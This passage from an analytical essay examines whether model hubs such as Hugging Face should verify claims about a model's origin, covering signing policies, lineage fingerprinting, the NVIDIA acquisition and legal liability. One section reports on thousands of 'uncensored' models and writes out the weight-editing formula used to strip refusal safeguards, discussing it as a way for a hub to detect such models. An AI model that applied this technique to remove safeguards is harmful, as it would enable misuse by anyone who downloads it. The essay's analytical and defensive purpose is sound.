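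Hugging Face could afford more staff than PyPI, which relies on sponsors. It could also spread out the work by testing new uploads and the most popular models first. But a cost estimate that includes only machines leaves out staff, which is probably the larger expense.

### Which policies made publishers sign

The closest precedents are signatures on software packages. The table's 2023 figures are from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, a study that included Hugging Face. The later figures are from PyPI's own review of 2025 and from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which sampled packages that release new versions regularly. Maven Central distributes Java packages, npm distributes JavaScript packages, and Docker Hub distributes containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

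| Site | Policy | Signed in 2023 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Compulsory since 2005 | 97.1% of files | 99% of sampled packages |
| PyPI | Old signatures dropped in 2023, new ones automatic for some projects since 2024 | 0.2% of files | 17% of uploads in 2025 |
| npm | Voluntary, with growing encouragement | Not studied | 51.4% of popular packages, 25.9% of randomly chosen ones |
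| Docker Hub | Optional tool | 1.0% of image versions | Service closing in December 2026 |
| Hugging Face | No stated policy | 0.1% of commits | No comparable figure |

Requiring signatures clearly did the most to increase signing. Famous attacks had little effect: the 2024 study found no discernible rise in signing after the SolarWinds attack, and little change on Docker Hub after a break-in there in 2019. The sites' own decisions mattered more. Signing fell on PyPI after the site removed the pages and features that encouraged it, and rose on Docker Hub after a redesign that showed more information about each image. These are correlations, and Java programmers may differ from people who upload models, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 97% and 1%.

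Even with compulsory signing, about 27% of Maven Central's signatures from 2023 failed verification, mostly because the public key had expired, was missing or was faulty. Docker Hub had no invalid signatures, because its signing tool checked each one when creating it. Hugging Face did worst on both how often signatures were used and how often they were valid. Of roughly 2 million commits in the study's 2023 sample, about 1,240 were signed and only 296, or about one in 6,800, had valid signatures.

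The study also found that starting to sign was the hardest part. Outside Maven Central, a package with one signed release was around 40 times as likely as the average package to have its next release signed. PyPI later removed most of the effort of starting. Since November 2024, projects that publish through Trusted Publishing and PyPI's standard GitHub tool have produced attestations automatically. Trail of Bits, the security company that did much of the development, told existing users of Trusted Publishing in *Attestations* (2024) that they probably wouldn't have to change anything.

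In 2025, 17% of uploads included an attestation and just over 20% came through Trusted Publishing, so most developers who could get an attestation without extra work did. The approach is limited because nearly 80% of uploads didn't come through Trusted Publishing. A model hub could sign automatically for developers who publish from a build system, but not for a student who uploads a model by hand from a notebook.

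On npm, which GitHub runs, developers can attach "provenance" to a package, a signed record of its source code and the automated job that built it. GitHub wanted a related feature, trusted publishing, to spread on its own, but GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* says that attackers "are not waiting" and urges projects to adopt trusted publishing as soon as possible.

In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found signed records or similar publishing data for only 2.0–6.6% of packages on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io (the Rust registry), which is less encouraging than the npm figures in the table. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in about 29 months, whereas Solarin and colleagues looked at the latest version of every package, including abandoned ones. The lower range is probably the better guide for a model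 hub. In the 2024 study's data, fewer than a quarter of Hugging Face models had five or more commits, so most uploaders would have little reason to set up a signing system.

Small obstacles also discourage publishers. OpenJS Foundation's *publishing securely on npm* says that a capital letter in the wrong place can break provenance and make publishing fail, and that anyone who maintains hundreds of packages must set up each one by hand. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) notes that provenance doesn't work for private source code. Many AI companies keep their training code private, so a model hub that copied npm's rules would exclude them.

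The same announcement says that npm will accept uploads only from the workflow the owner has authorised. According to the OpenJS Foundation, though, maintainers could still publish with an ordinary access token, and someone who took over an account could switch trusted publishing off. The restriction does little good if packages can still be published without it. In March 2026 an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular package that had previously used trusted publishing.

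### Did users check the results?

Docker's signing system, Content Trust, was off by default for people who downloaded images, and Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of downloads used it. When some of its certificates began to expire in August 2025, downloads of official images started to fail for the few users who had turned signature checking on. As a workaround, Docker suggested turning it off again. Docker will shut the service down completely on 8 December 2026, and publishers who still want signatures will have to re-sign their images with another tool.

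Python's standard installer, pip, doesn't check attestations either. *PEP 740*, which defines Python's attestations, deliberately makes no recommendation about whether pip should check them. The maker of a small checking tool listed on PyPI plans to retire it as soon as pip checks attestations itself. Microsoft's NuGet registry can countersign packages, but its installer doesn't enforce these signatures by default, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

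In November 2025 pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, added an optional rule that lets users enforce such checks. With the rule on, pnpm refuses to install a release that has weaker evidence behind it than an earlier release of the same package. A trusted publisher ranks above provenance, and provenance above no evidence. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public code repositories that had turned the rule on.

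He tested it on the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones. It blocked 1.6% of installs in the popular group and 7.6% in the other, mostly because of legitimate releases. One security fix caused 14 of the 16 blocked installs in the popular group. In June 2023 the maintainers of semver, a package with a billion downloads a week, fixed a flaw in version 7 and published the fix with provenance. A month later one of them added the same fix to version 6 by hand, without provenance. pnpm flags the missing provenance as a "possible package takeover" and blocks the repaired version.

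The rule also missed most of the malicious releases in 12 incidents that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, in which attackers had published with stolen credentials. It flagged 17 of the 41 releases, all from five incidents in which the package already had signed evidence. In the other seven, the packages had no earlier evidence to compare with. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence. In most cases, provenance from their own code repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not whose it is.

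Waiting a day before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, since people usually found and removed them within hours. The evidence rule flagged the other five, so it can catch releases that a waiting period misses. Waiting might help with models too, since the fake Privacy Filter collected its reported downloads in less than a day.

Signed records help less than one might expect, even for people who check a package's origin. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild a sample of 34,005 packages from their public source code and compared the results with the published files. Among packages without signed records, 53–87% of successful rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. Packages with signed records did much better, but the records mainly identified projects that were already careful. When the researchers ignored the records and worked out the right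 source version from other clues, the share of these packages they could verify fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and on RubyGems it rose slightly.

Some records pointed to the wrong version of the source. This can happen without anyone lying, because a build job may edit the code before publishing the package while the record lists the version that started the job. A signed statement about a model's base could be wrong in the same way if an automated system recorded the model a developer first selected instead of the one they eventually trained.

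### Checking on the hub or on the user's machine

A hub can check a model once and help every visitor, including those who have never heard of signatures. But an intruder who controls the site can change both the model and the tick that marks it as verified. *signing is for the bad days* (2026) describes the opposite approach, which assumes that somebody has already broken into part of the system. Download tools check files against keys that the intruder hopefully doesn't have.

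CoSAI recommends that both hubs and users verify signatures. A hub should do so before anyone downloads the model, and it may reject models with invalid signatures. CoSAI says the hub's check adds "limited value" for users, who should verify the signature anyway, ideally just before loading the model into memory. That is true for users who do verify it. But if users of model hubs behave like Docker's, nearly all of them will skip this step and have only the hub's check.

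Download software could close much of this gap by verifying signatures automatically, which requires little more than hashing the files. It could also record the expected signer at the first download, as pnpm does with the evidence behind earlier releases. The rule for comparing signers would need care, however. Santos-Grueiro found that comparing the full identity in each certificate would have raised an alarm for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signatures, largely because the identity includes the name of the code branch or release. Ignoring that part reduced the share to 13.9%.

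Lineage tests are less suited to the user's machine because everyone who downloaded a model would repeat the same test and get the same answer. The tests can run there, since modelDNA runs on a laptop and its reference collection is a 57 MB download. But if a million people each spent two minutes testing the same model, they would use about 33,000 machine-hours, a third of the time needed to fingerprint the entire hub.

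It would make more sense for the hub to run the test once and publish a signed result with enough detail for others to repeat it. The user's software could then check both the hub's signature and the publisher's. Sigstore similarly proposes letting users either verify a model's signature themselves or rely on the result the hub displays.

Companies can also check models before letting them into their systems. For containers, Docker recommends tools such as Kyverno, which can verify signatures before a container reaches a company's servers. A hospital's IT department could similarly block unsigned models, or hold back any model whose stated base conflicts with the hub's test results, without asking doctors to read certificates.

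Somebody would still have to handle exceptions. More than a third of the repositories that use pnpm's rule exempt at least one release from it. Santos-Grueiro advises naming the exact version in each exemption, because a team that exempted the whole axios package to get one legitimate release would also have let in the attacker's release that came next. The equivalent for a model is to approve one specific commit.

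## The arguments for and against verification by the hub

Several researchers have argued for parts of the case that a model hub should check origin claims as a matter of course, but none of them seems to have made the whole argument. It needs five premises:

1. Claims about a model's origin are often missing or wrong.
2. These gaps and errors cause harm.
3. A hub can check some of the claims reliably.
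4. A hub can do this more cheaply than each user could.
5. Too few people use optional checks.

If all five premises are true, a hub should run at least some checks by default, unless the checks do more damage than they prevent. None is obviously false, but some have much better evidence than others.

### How many claims are missing, and how many are false?

*Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known figure on missing claims. It maps which models on the site descend from which, and concludes that over 60% of the map is unknown, mainly because uploaders often don't name a parent. The site then had about 1.5 million models, but the researchers found only about 400,000 documented links between them. Since some models have several parents, at most 27% of models can have named one.

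In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) found that 117,245 of 760,460 models (15.4%) named a base model in July 2024. Only 37.8% stated a licence in a form that software can read, and 9.9% named a training dataset, although nearly every model must have had one.

These figures make the problem look bigger than it is. An empty base_model field is correct for a model that someone trained from scratch. In Stalnaker and colleagues' data, six of the ten most common model names, including ppo-LunarLander-v2, belong to small game-playing programs that learners usually train from scratch as an exercise. Those six names alone cover about 18,000 models.

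Most models also have very few users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face's download records, counting each user at most once a day for each model. About 0.15% of the models on the site, or 2,875 models, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. More than half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, and together they accounted for only 2.4% of the total.

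Downloads are even more concentrated in Stalnaker and colleagues' data. The 187 models with the most downloads or likes had 79.7% of all downloads, but one audio classifier had more than a third of the total. Without that classifier, the other 186 would have about 68% of the remaining downloads.

So if the aim is to protect as many downloads as possible, a hub can ignore most of the missing entries. But popular models have gaps too. Eight of the 187 were quantized versions of other models, yet none had its parent listed. Horwitz and colleagues point to MobileNet, an image model with over 70 million downloads a month and only five documented fine-tunes. Unpopular models can also do damage. The five files with hidden malware that Düzgün found had far too few downloads to be among the most popular models.

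There is much less evidence about false claims than about missing ones. Stalnaker and colleagues found 675 models listed as their own base, and 2,501 entries that didn't match any model they could find. Another 16,477 entries gave a model's name without the account it belongs to. The entry "roberta-base" probably means Facebook's model, but 39 other models had the same name.

Few of these entries are likely to be lies. Some were probably correct when the uploader typed them. For example, 3,038 references to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, stopped working after the model disappeared from its original address.

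The value of lineage tests depends mostly on how often uploaders name a real model that isn't the true parent, and nobody appears to have measured this. A hub could estimate it by testing a random sample of 1,000 claims, which would take about 33 machine-hours at two minutes each. People would have to review the failures by hand, because most of the claims that failed would probably be honest, as in the earlier example. If 5% of the sample were false, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. For now, there is strong evidence that claims are often missing, but it is only plausible that they are often false.

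### What harm does a missing or false parent do?

Ogawa and colleagues describe three groups of people who need to know a model's real lineage. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular model needs to know that it received a descendant of that model and not of a cheaper one. The owner of a licensed model needs to find all the models descended from it, directly or indirectly. A security team needs to know which models could have inherited a flaw.

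A model card that names the wrong base model can be worse for a security team than one that names none. Ogawa and colleagues cite research finding that hostile prompts designed for a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts designed for unrelated models. They also cite a method for detecting backdoors that works less well without the base model's weights. A team that believed a false model card would test the model with the wrong prompts and compare it with the wrong weights.

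The best data are on licences. Stalnaker and colleagues compared 274,104 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence changed in 66,460 of them (24%). In 19,435 pairs, the parent had a licence and the child stated none. In 11,001, the parent's licence allowed only non-commercial use, but the child's was Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. If the customer-service firm built its chatbot on one of these 11,001 child models, it would check the licence, see Apache 2.0 and sell the product. It could then be breaching the terms of a parent model it has never heard of, but this isn't certain because courts haven't settled how copyright law treats fine-tuned models.

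These licence figures are weak evidence for lineage tests, though, because Stalnaker and colleagues could find the mismatches only where uploaders had named the parents. Stating the correct lineage didn't stop those uploaders from changing the licence. A simple program that compares the two licence fields would have caught these cases without examining any weights. The worst recent incidents on Hugging Face, such as the fake Privacy Filter, involved malicious code, not false ancestry. There seems to be no published count of people harmed by false claims about a model's parent.

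The reply is that a licence check works only when the base_model field is correct. If a hub compared licences but never tested lineage, an uploader who wanted to drop a non-commercial condition could leave the field empty. The harm is also hard to see, since a firm that doesn't know it has breached a licence can't report it. This reply is fair, but it only explains why evidence of harm is missing. Harm that nobody has measured is a good enough reason to ask an uploader for a correction, but a poor reason to delete a model.

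### Which claims can a hub check reliably?

Signatures and hashes give nearly certain answers to narrow questions, and fingerprints can usually confirm a named parent when the model is an ordinary fine-tune. Some checks don't need the weights. A program can spot a model that names itself as its parent, an address that doesn't exist, or the same parent entered repeatedly (one uploader entered it 64 times). Stalnaker and colleagues recommend that hubs run such automatic checks wherever they are easy to set up, but say hubs shouldn't have to curate the metadata of every model.

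Upload dates are another clue that is easy to check. Horwitz and colleagues found that the dates fitted the claimed order of descent in 99.73% of the documented relationships. A hub could query the remaining 0.27%, or about 1,100 of the 400,000 links. Many would have innocent explanations, such as a company moving the parent model to a new address after the child appeared.

A sceptic will say that such checks catch only careless people. Someone who knows how a fingerprint works can change the weights to defeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had thought robust, and they don't claim that modelDNA would withstand an opponent with the resources to retrain a model. Someone who lied about a model's origin might then pass the check and look more trustworthy as a result.

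But most people who get the field wrong are probably careless. Ogawa and colleagues mention forgotten entries, mistyped ones and copies that third parties re-upload. The names of Llama models also suggest carelessness. According to Stalnaker and colleagues, the Llama 3 licence requires the name of a derived model to begin with "llama3", and only 14.2% of the models under that licence complied. Yet 72.6% had "llama" somewhere in the name, which people trying to hide a Llama parent would be unlikely to include.

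An uploader who wants to hide a model's real parent only has to make the weights look less like the parent's. Faking a famous parent is harder, because the weights have to closely resemble the famous model's while the model still works. The easiest way to do that is to start from the famous model, which makes the claim true. A hub can therefore be fairly confident when it confirms a parent, even if some uploaders are dishonest.

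### Why the hub and not each user?

One test by the hub can serve everyone, whereas a user who wanted the same answer would have to know that lineage tools exist, install one and understand the result. Testing the 2,875 models that account for half of all downloads would take only about 96 machine-hours.

However, other organisations could also test a model once for everybody. Bin Adil and Aamir already publish a family tree of 55 models with the evidence for every link, and their software refreshes the data weekly. A university or non-profit could do the same on a larger scale, without a hub's commercial interests, and its mistakes wouldn't automatically appear on the model's own page.

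This is a good reason to welcome outside checks, but outsiders have less access than the hub does. Stalnaker and colleagues couldn't get 7,258 model cards through Hugging Face's standard interface, nearly always because users first had to accept the owner's terms. Meta restricts its Llama models in this way, so an outsider must get access from Meta before testing whether a model descends from Llama. Models also disappear from the site, as had 1,612 of the 33,870 original models that Horwitz and colleagues identified. A hub could fingerprint every model on arrival and keep the fingerprint after the owner deletes the weights.

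The hub can also contact the uploader about a wrong entry before the model goes online, when nobody else has seen the error. An outsider usually finds it later and has to raise it in public, where a correction can look like an accusation.

A university would also have to answer appeals, probably with fewer people than the hub.

### Would optional checks be enough?

The record of optional checks is poor. Hardly anyone signed commits on Hugging Face or used Docker's signing system.

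Stalnaker and colleagues offer an explanation for why model cards in particular contain so many errors. A software project has a list of the packages it needs, and if the list is wrong, the software won't install properly, so the developer soon notices. But a model works equally well whatever parent its card lists, so the uploader never sees an error message, and a correct entry would mostly benefit strangers who come along later.

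One could reply that people are documenting more without being required to. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found a stated base for 29.6% of models, about twice the share in July 2024. Better forms might raise the figure further. Hugging Face's form has no proper place for a teacher model, and perhaps for this reason, Stalnaker and colleagues found 1,416 cases of uploaders listing a model as a training dataset. Even careful uploaders can be unsure what to enter. The account TheBloke, which had published 3,863 models, noted on one card that it had asked Hugging Face how to record two licences and that the company had no official position yet.

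Hubs should improve these forms whatever else they do. Stalnaker and colleagues suggest that the software look up the parent while the uploader types, and store its permanent number as well as its name. That would prevent dead links and ambiguous names, but uploaders could still leave the field empty or choose the wrong parent from the menu. Not all documentation is improving. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025.

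A built-in check also doesn't have to be compulsory for uploaders. If someone leaves the base-model field empty, the hub could run the test and ask, "Did you start from Mistral-7B?" Most honest uploaders would click yes. Hugging Face has already written model cards for other publishers, including Microsoft, and noted that its own team wrote them.

However, the uploader needs to confirm any suggestion. Horwitz and colleagues predicted missing licences from those of closely related models and were right 85% of the time, compared with about 50% when they guessed the most common licence in the wider family. That is accurate enough to pre-fill a form, but a hub that displayed the guesses as facts would give the wrong licence for about one model in seven.

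### When users take a badge as a promise of safety

Built-in verification could backfire even if all five premises are true. One worry is that visitors will take a tick next to a model's origin to mean that the model is safe to run. The tick would be accurate for both PoisonGPT and the joke model about football, because it confirms only where a model came from.

A serious objection to verification is that a user who would have tested an unknown model carefully may skip the tests because of the tick, and would then be worse off than with no information. No one seems to have published this argument in the debate about model hubs. CoSAI comes closest by warning about what a signature doesn't guarantee, but it recommends signing anyway.

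The absence of a mark can also mislead people. If the hub shows a warning only when a test contradicts the uploader's claim, visitors may assume that every model without a warning has passed, including models in formats the software can't read.

The objection is a strong argument against ticks but a fairly weak one against telling people what a test found, because most of the problem depends on wording. "Weights closely match Mistral-7B" is much harder to misread than "Verified", and "not tested" is better than a blank space. The hub should also keep the lineage result apart from the malware scan, so that nobody confuses them. It could easily test whether this works by showing visitors several versions of a page and asking which models they would run on a work computer. If the lineage label makes people more willing to run a dangerous file, the hub should change or remove it.

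### Would checks push out anonymous and small uploaders?

Many of the people who publish popular models don't belong to any known organisation. Longpre and colleagues found that unaffiliated individuals' share of downloads grew from about 17% in the period up to 2022 to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69% to 37%. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of recent downloads. In Stalnaker and colleagues' data, 61.5% of the 190,136 account holders had published only one model.

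An identity check could hurt these people even if it were optional. If the hub put verified publishers first in its search results, everyone else would lose visitors. A company can prove in an afternoon that it owns a web domain, but a student may not have one. Some uploaders also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employer who dislikes side projects. The figures from Longpre and colleagues show how many downloads could be affected, though they don't make this argument, and nobody else seems to have published it about model hubs.

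The objection applies only to identity checks, since a lineage test doesn't need the uploader's name. A pseudonymous publisher can also sign every model with the same key, so users can see that the models come from the same person without learning who it is. The hub could reserve name checks for accounts that present themselves as an organisation. That would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter without requiring hobbyists to prove their identity.

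Lineage tests might even help unknown uploaders. A cautious user who wants a compressed copy of a Qwen model will pick one from a well-known account. If the hub confirmed that a stranger's copy closely matches the original, the stranger's lack of reputation would matter less. The greater danger for small developers is a wrong result, which they would find harder to contest than Upstage did.

### From checking ancestry to policing content

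A hub that can trace a model's descendants could use the same tools to remove them. The dispute over "uncensored" models shows why it might want to. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". These tags mean that someone has removed the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

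Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to produce malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that its maker had either purpose. In early October the company took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Other models from the same uploader stayed online, including another GLM-5.3 version without refusals. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

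George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called models with their safeguards removed "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a risk in offering ready-made models to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a removal tool called Heretic, calls the safeguards censorship and says that removing them just makes a model answer. Andrew Arditi, who did some of the research on which the removal technique is based, said he felt "a bit torn".

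None of them mentions lineage tools, and nobody seems to have argued in print that this dispute leads to those tools, but the inference is a small one. The figure of 6,500 depends on tags and names that uploaders choose. If Hugging Face began to delete models with these tags, uploaders would stop using them, and the company would have to look at the weights.

A lineage test could find the descendants of GLM-5.3 under any name, but by itself it wouldn't separate an uncensored version from a medical one. Once the hub knows the parent, however, it can subtract the parent's weights and examine what changed. In the method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, the developer finds a direction *r* in the model's internal calculations that is associated with refusing. *r* is a list of numbers with length 1. The developer then replaces each affected weight matrix *W* with

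*W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*).

Each row of the part that the developer subtracts is a multiple of the same list, *r*ᵀ*W*. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely produces such a simple change. A hub that had built a lineage system would therefore have much of what it needed to search for uncensored models, although further training or strong compression could make the pattern harder to detect.

People who agree with Kurtz may see this as an advantage. But the same system could also help a hub meet a government's demand to remove every descendant of a Chinese model, or a company's demand to remove all derivatives of a model it regretted releasing. A hub that didn't know which models were related could reply that it was unable to comply.

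That excuse is already weak, because modelDNA is free and anyone can download the weights of most models. A government that wants a list of descendants can pay someone to make one. If a hub refused to test lineage, ordinary users would go without the information, but a determined government could still get it. A written rule that a lineage result alone is never grounds for removal would help more, along with a public reason for each model the hub takes down. Hugging Face's silence about the October removal is a reason to have the rule in place before testing begins.

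### If someone breaks into the hub

A hub that vouches for models is a more attractive target for intruders, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that the risk is realistic. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. The company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or apps.

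That finding is reassuring but limited. The company said it had "verified" that its published software packages and container images were clean, but it said only that it had found no sign of tampering with public models. It didn't say how it had checked the millions of models on the site, or whether it had compared them with copies that the intruder couldn't have reached. It also published the statement on 16 July, within days of detecting the intrusion, while outside specialists were still investigating.

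The finding also covers only changes an intruder might have made. If an uploader had published a malicious model a month earlier, it would count as untampered because the file would be as its owner left it.

CoSAI's advice that users should verify signatures themselves, whatever the hub displays, reflects the same concern about trusting the hub. The objection shouldn't rule out verification, because a hub without any checks can also serve altered files after a break-in, and its users have even less chance of noticing. But it does affect how a hub should store its results. The hub could sign each result together with the model's hash, keep the signing key away from the servers that run the website, and record the result in a public log. If an intruder then swapped the model, outsiders could find that it no longer matched the log. After the next break-in, the company could compare every model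 with the log and report what it had checked, which is much better evidence than an absence of warning signs.

### NVIDIA as owner and publisher

NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so it would own the site that checks models while also publishing models there. In its announcement, NVIDIA calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to the platform, with more than 500 models. The purchase should close in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials at the US Justice Department have asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, though such an inquiry isn't evidence that the company has done anything wrong.

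A critic named Hartford sees a conflict of interest. He or she told Fortune (2026) that Hugging Face is the "gatekeeper for model releases" through Transformers, its widely used software library, and that NVIDIA's ownership will give it a reason to favour NVIDIA over competitors. Hartford argues that ordinary incentives are enough to cause this, without any conspiracy. Hugging Face's founders once had similar concerns about their independence. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 they turned down a $500 million investment that would have made NVIDIA the largest minority shareholder. According to Gizmodo, company executives were still describing neutrality as the source of the platform's strength in January 2026.

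In Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, answered for the company that the platform can grow only if developers trust it, so NVIDIA has an incentive to keep it neutral. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argued that the deal would spread power more widely, because companies that sell access to closed models now hold so much of it.

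This exchange was mostly about hardware and market power. In its announcement, NVIDIA promises that developers will be free to choose their models, clouds and chips, but it doesn't mention how the site will rank models or check where they come from. Nobody seems to have published the objection as it applies to verification, but NVIDIA's own Nemotron models offer a test case. Of the Nemotron models that Chang and colleagues studied, more than half were built on Qwen, and almost none of those mention Qwen in their names. A lineage label would put the name of a Chinese model on the pages of NVIDIA's own products, where some customers would rather not see it. NVIDIA already documents these base models, so there is no sign that it wants to hide them, but it would still have a reason to prefer a small label.

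Boitano's argument is convincing about blatant favouritism, which developers would notice and resent, but less so about small technical choices. If a hub raised modelDNA's threshold for a match from 0.90 to 0.95, hardly anyone would object, but the weakest true match in Bin Adil and Aamir's test would no longer count. A hub's owner could make many such choices in good faith and still end up with rules that suit its own models.

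NVIDIA could also learn a lot about its rivals from the tests. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra says the company will see which models and designs are gaining popularity weeks before they reach the mainstream technology news. Fingerprints of private repositories would reveal more, including which base model a competitor had chosen for an unreleased product. The hub should therefore test private models only when their owners ask.

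For public models, the hub can manage most of the conflict of interest if outsiders can repeat the tests. The hub would also have to announce every change to its thresholds and apply the same rules to Nemotron as to a student's first upload. Appeals are harder because they depend on judgement. When an appeal concerns a model from NVIDIA or one of its competitors, someone outside the company should decide it.

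## Who is responsible for checking a claimed origin

Suppose an uploader fine-tunes a model whose licence allows only non-commercial use, leaves the base_model field empty, and labels the result Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. A customer-service firm downloads it, builds a chatbot and sells it to hotels. A year later, the base model's developer recognises its weights in the product and writes to the firm.

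Who is responsible depends on what "responsible" means. In this case, the uploader probably made the false claim, the hub could probably have caught it with the least effort, and the firm is probably legally liable.

### Who could have caught the hidden base?

| Party | Part in the false claim | What catching it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Made it | Nothing, if the uploader knows the base |
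| Developer of the base model | None | A search through millions of models |
| Hub | Displayed it | About two minutes of machine time, once |
| Company that deploys the model | May have repeated it to customers | The same two minutes at every company, plus someone who knows the tools |
| Agent that downloads the model | None | Two minutes, if it has a suitable tool |
| Whoever runs the agent | None | One rule that makes the agent check |

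The uploader doesn't always know which base model a model was built from. When the image-model site Civitai banned models that depict real people, its users copied thousands of them to Hugging Face to preserve them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Someone who archives a model this way may copy a false model card without knowing it's false.

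The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that reasoning, the uploader should be responsible for honest mistakes about a model's origin, because they can correct the entry in seconds. An uploader who is lying won't correct it, so responsibility should then pass to the hub, which can test the model once on behalf of all its users.

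The hub is in the best position to find the base model, but a firm that wants to use the model in a product is better placed to decide whether the licence permits it. A non-commercial licence would rule out the firm's product but let a university use the same model for research, and the hub doesn't know what each visitor plans to do.

### What uploaders promise Hugging Face

Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), content "must not be misleading". Uploaders are "solely responsible" for what they post, and they warrant that they have the right to post it. The wording on uploaders' responsibility was the same in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' archive of company policies (*Hugging Face Terms of Service*, 2026).

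The terms' rule against misleading content doesn't mention intent, so it also covers honest mistakes. The company's separate content policy is narrower on this point. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reproduces the August 2023 version, which restricts "fraudulent or intentionally deceptive" content, "inauthentic behavior" and content that violates an applicable licence. An uploader who names the wrong parent model by accident breaks the terms but isn't intentionally deceptive, while one who hides a parent with a non-commercial licence breaks both sets of rules. Neither the terms nor that list of restrictions mentions a model's ancestry.

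A Hugging Face co-founder has also said that impersonation without consent breaks the company's rules, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. That case concerned a real person's voice, but an account posing as OpenAI would presumably fall under the company's ban on deceptive content.

These promises give the firm in our example little protection. The uploader makes the warranty to Hugging Face, not to people who download the model, and the Apache licence disclaims any warranty that the work doesn't infringe someone else's rights. Hugging Face provides content "as is" and doesn't promise that it is accurate. For a free service, it also caps its liability at $50, except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence. The uploader must compensate Hugging Face for claims that arise from the upload, but Hugging Face is unlikely to recover much from a student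 who uses a pseudonym.

### Did the firm break a contract or infringe a copyright?

The firm never agreed to the base model's licence, so the developer would probably struggle to sue it for breach of contract. The uploader would be easier to sue, especially if they had to click to accept the licence. Gorwa and Veale note that Hugging Face lets a model's owner require this, and that courts generally take such agreements more seriously than terms a visitor could have ignored.

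To sue the firm, the developer would need a copyright claim. Under US law, a company can infringe copyright without knowing it. If the developer registered the work in time, it can ask for statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. The developer can instead claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits. In the EU, national courts can order even an innocent infringer to stop, and member states may let courts award the infringer's profits to the developer.

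Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights, which weakens this claim. An algorithm produces the weights, and copyright usually requires human authorship. If weights aren't protected, the developer may have a good case against an uploader it can't find, but none against the firm that earned money from the model.

Before the developer's letter arrived, the firm could say that it relied on the Apache label. If it keeps selling the chatbot after receiving the letter, a court could treat any infringement as deliberate, which raises the maximum statutory damages to $150,000 per work. In practice, the firm's biggest cost may be replacing the model in every hotel.

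### Why the EU's AI Act misses most fine-tunes

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the party that develops the model and releases it under its own name. It applies to providers anywhere in the world if they place a model on the EU market (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Uploading a model to a public hub can count as placing it on the market, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. But the developer remains the provider even when somebody else hosts the repository (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*), so a hub doesn't take on the provider's duties just by hosting a model.

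According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

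A non-commercial licence shouldn't qualify for that exemption, because it restricts use. So if the hidden base in our example is a general-purpose model covered by the Act, its developer owes documentation to companies that build on it. The firm could use that documentation, but it doesn't know it is one of those companies.

The uploader probably has no obligations, because under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the base model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training the same network takes about the same computation per token, so the uploader would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. A set of customer conversations with 100 million tokens is one fifty-thousandth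 of that.

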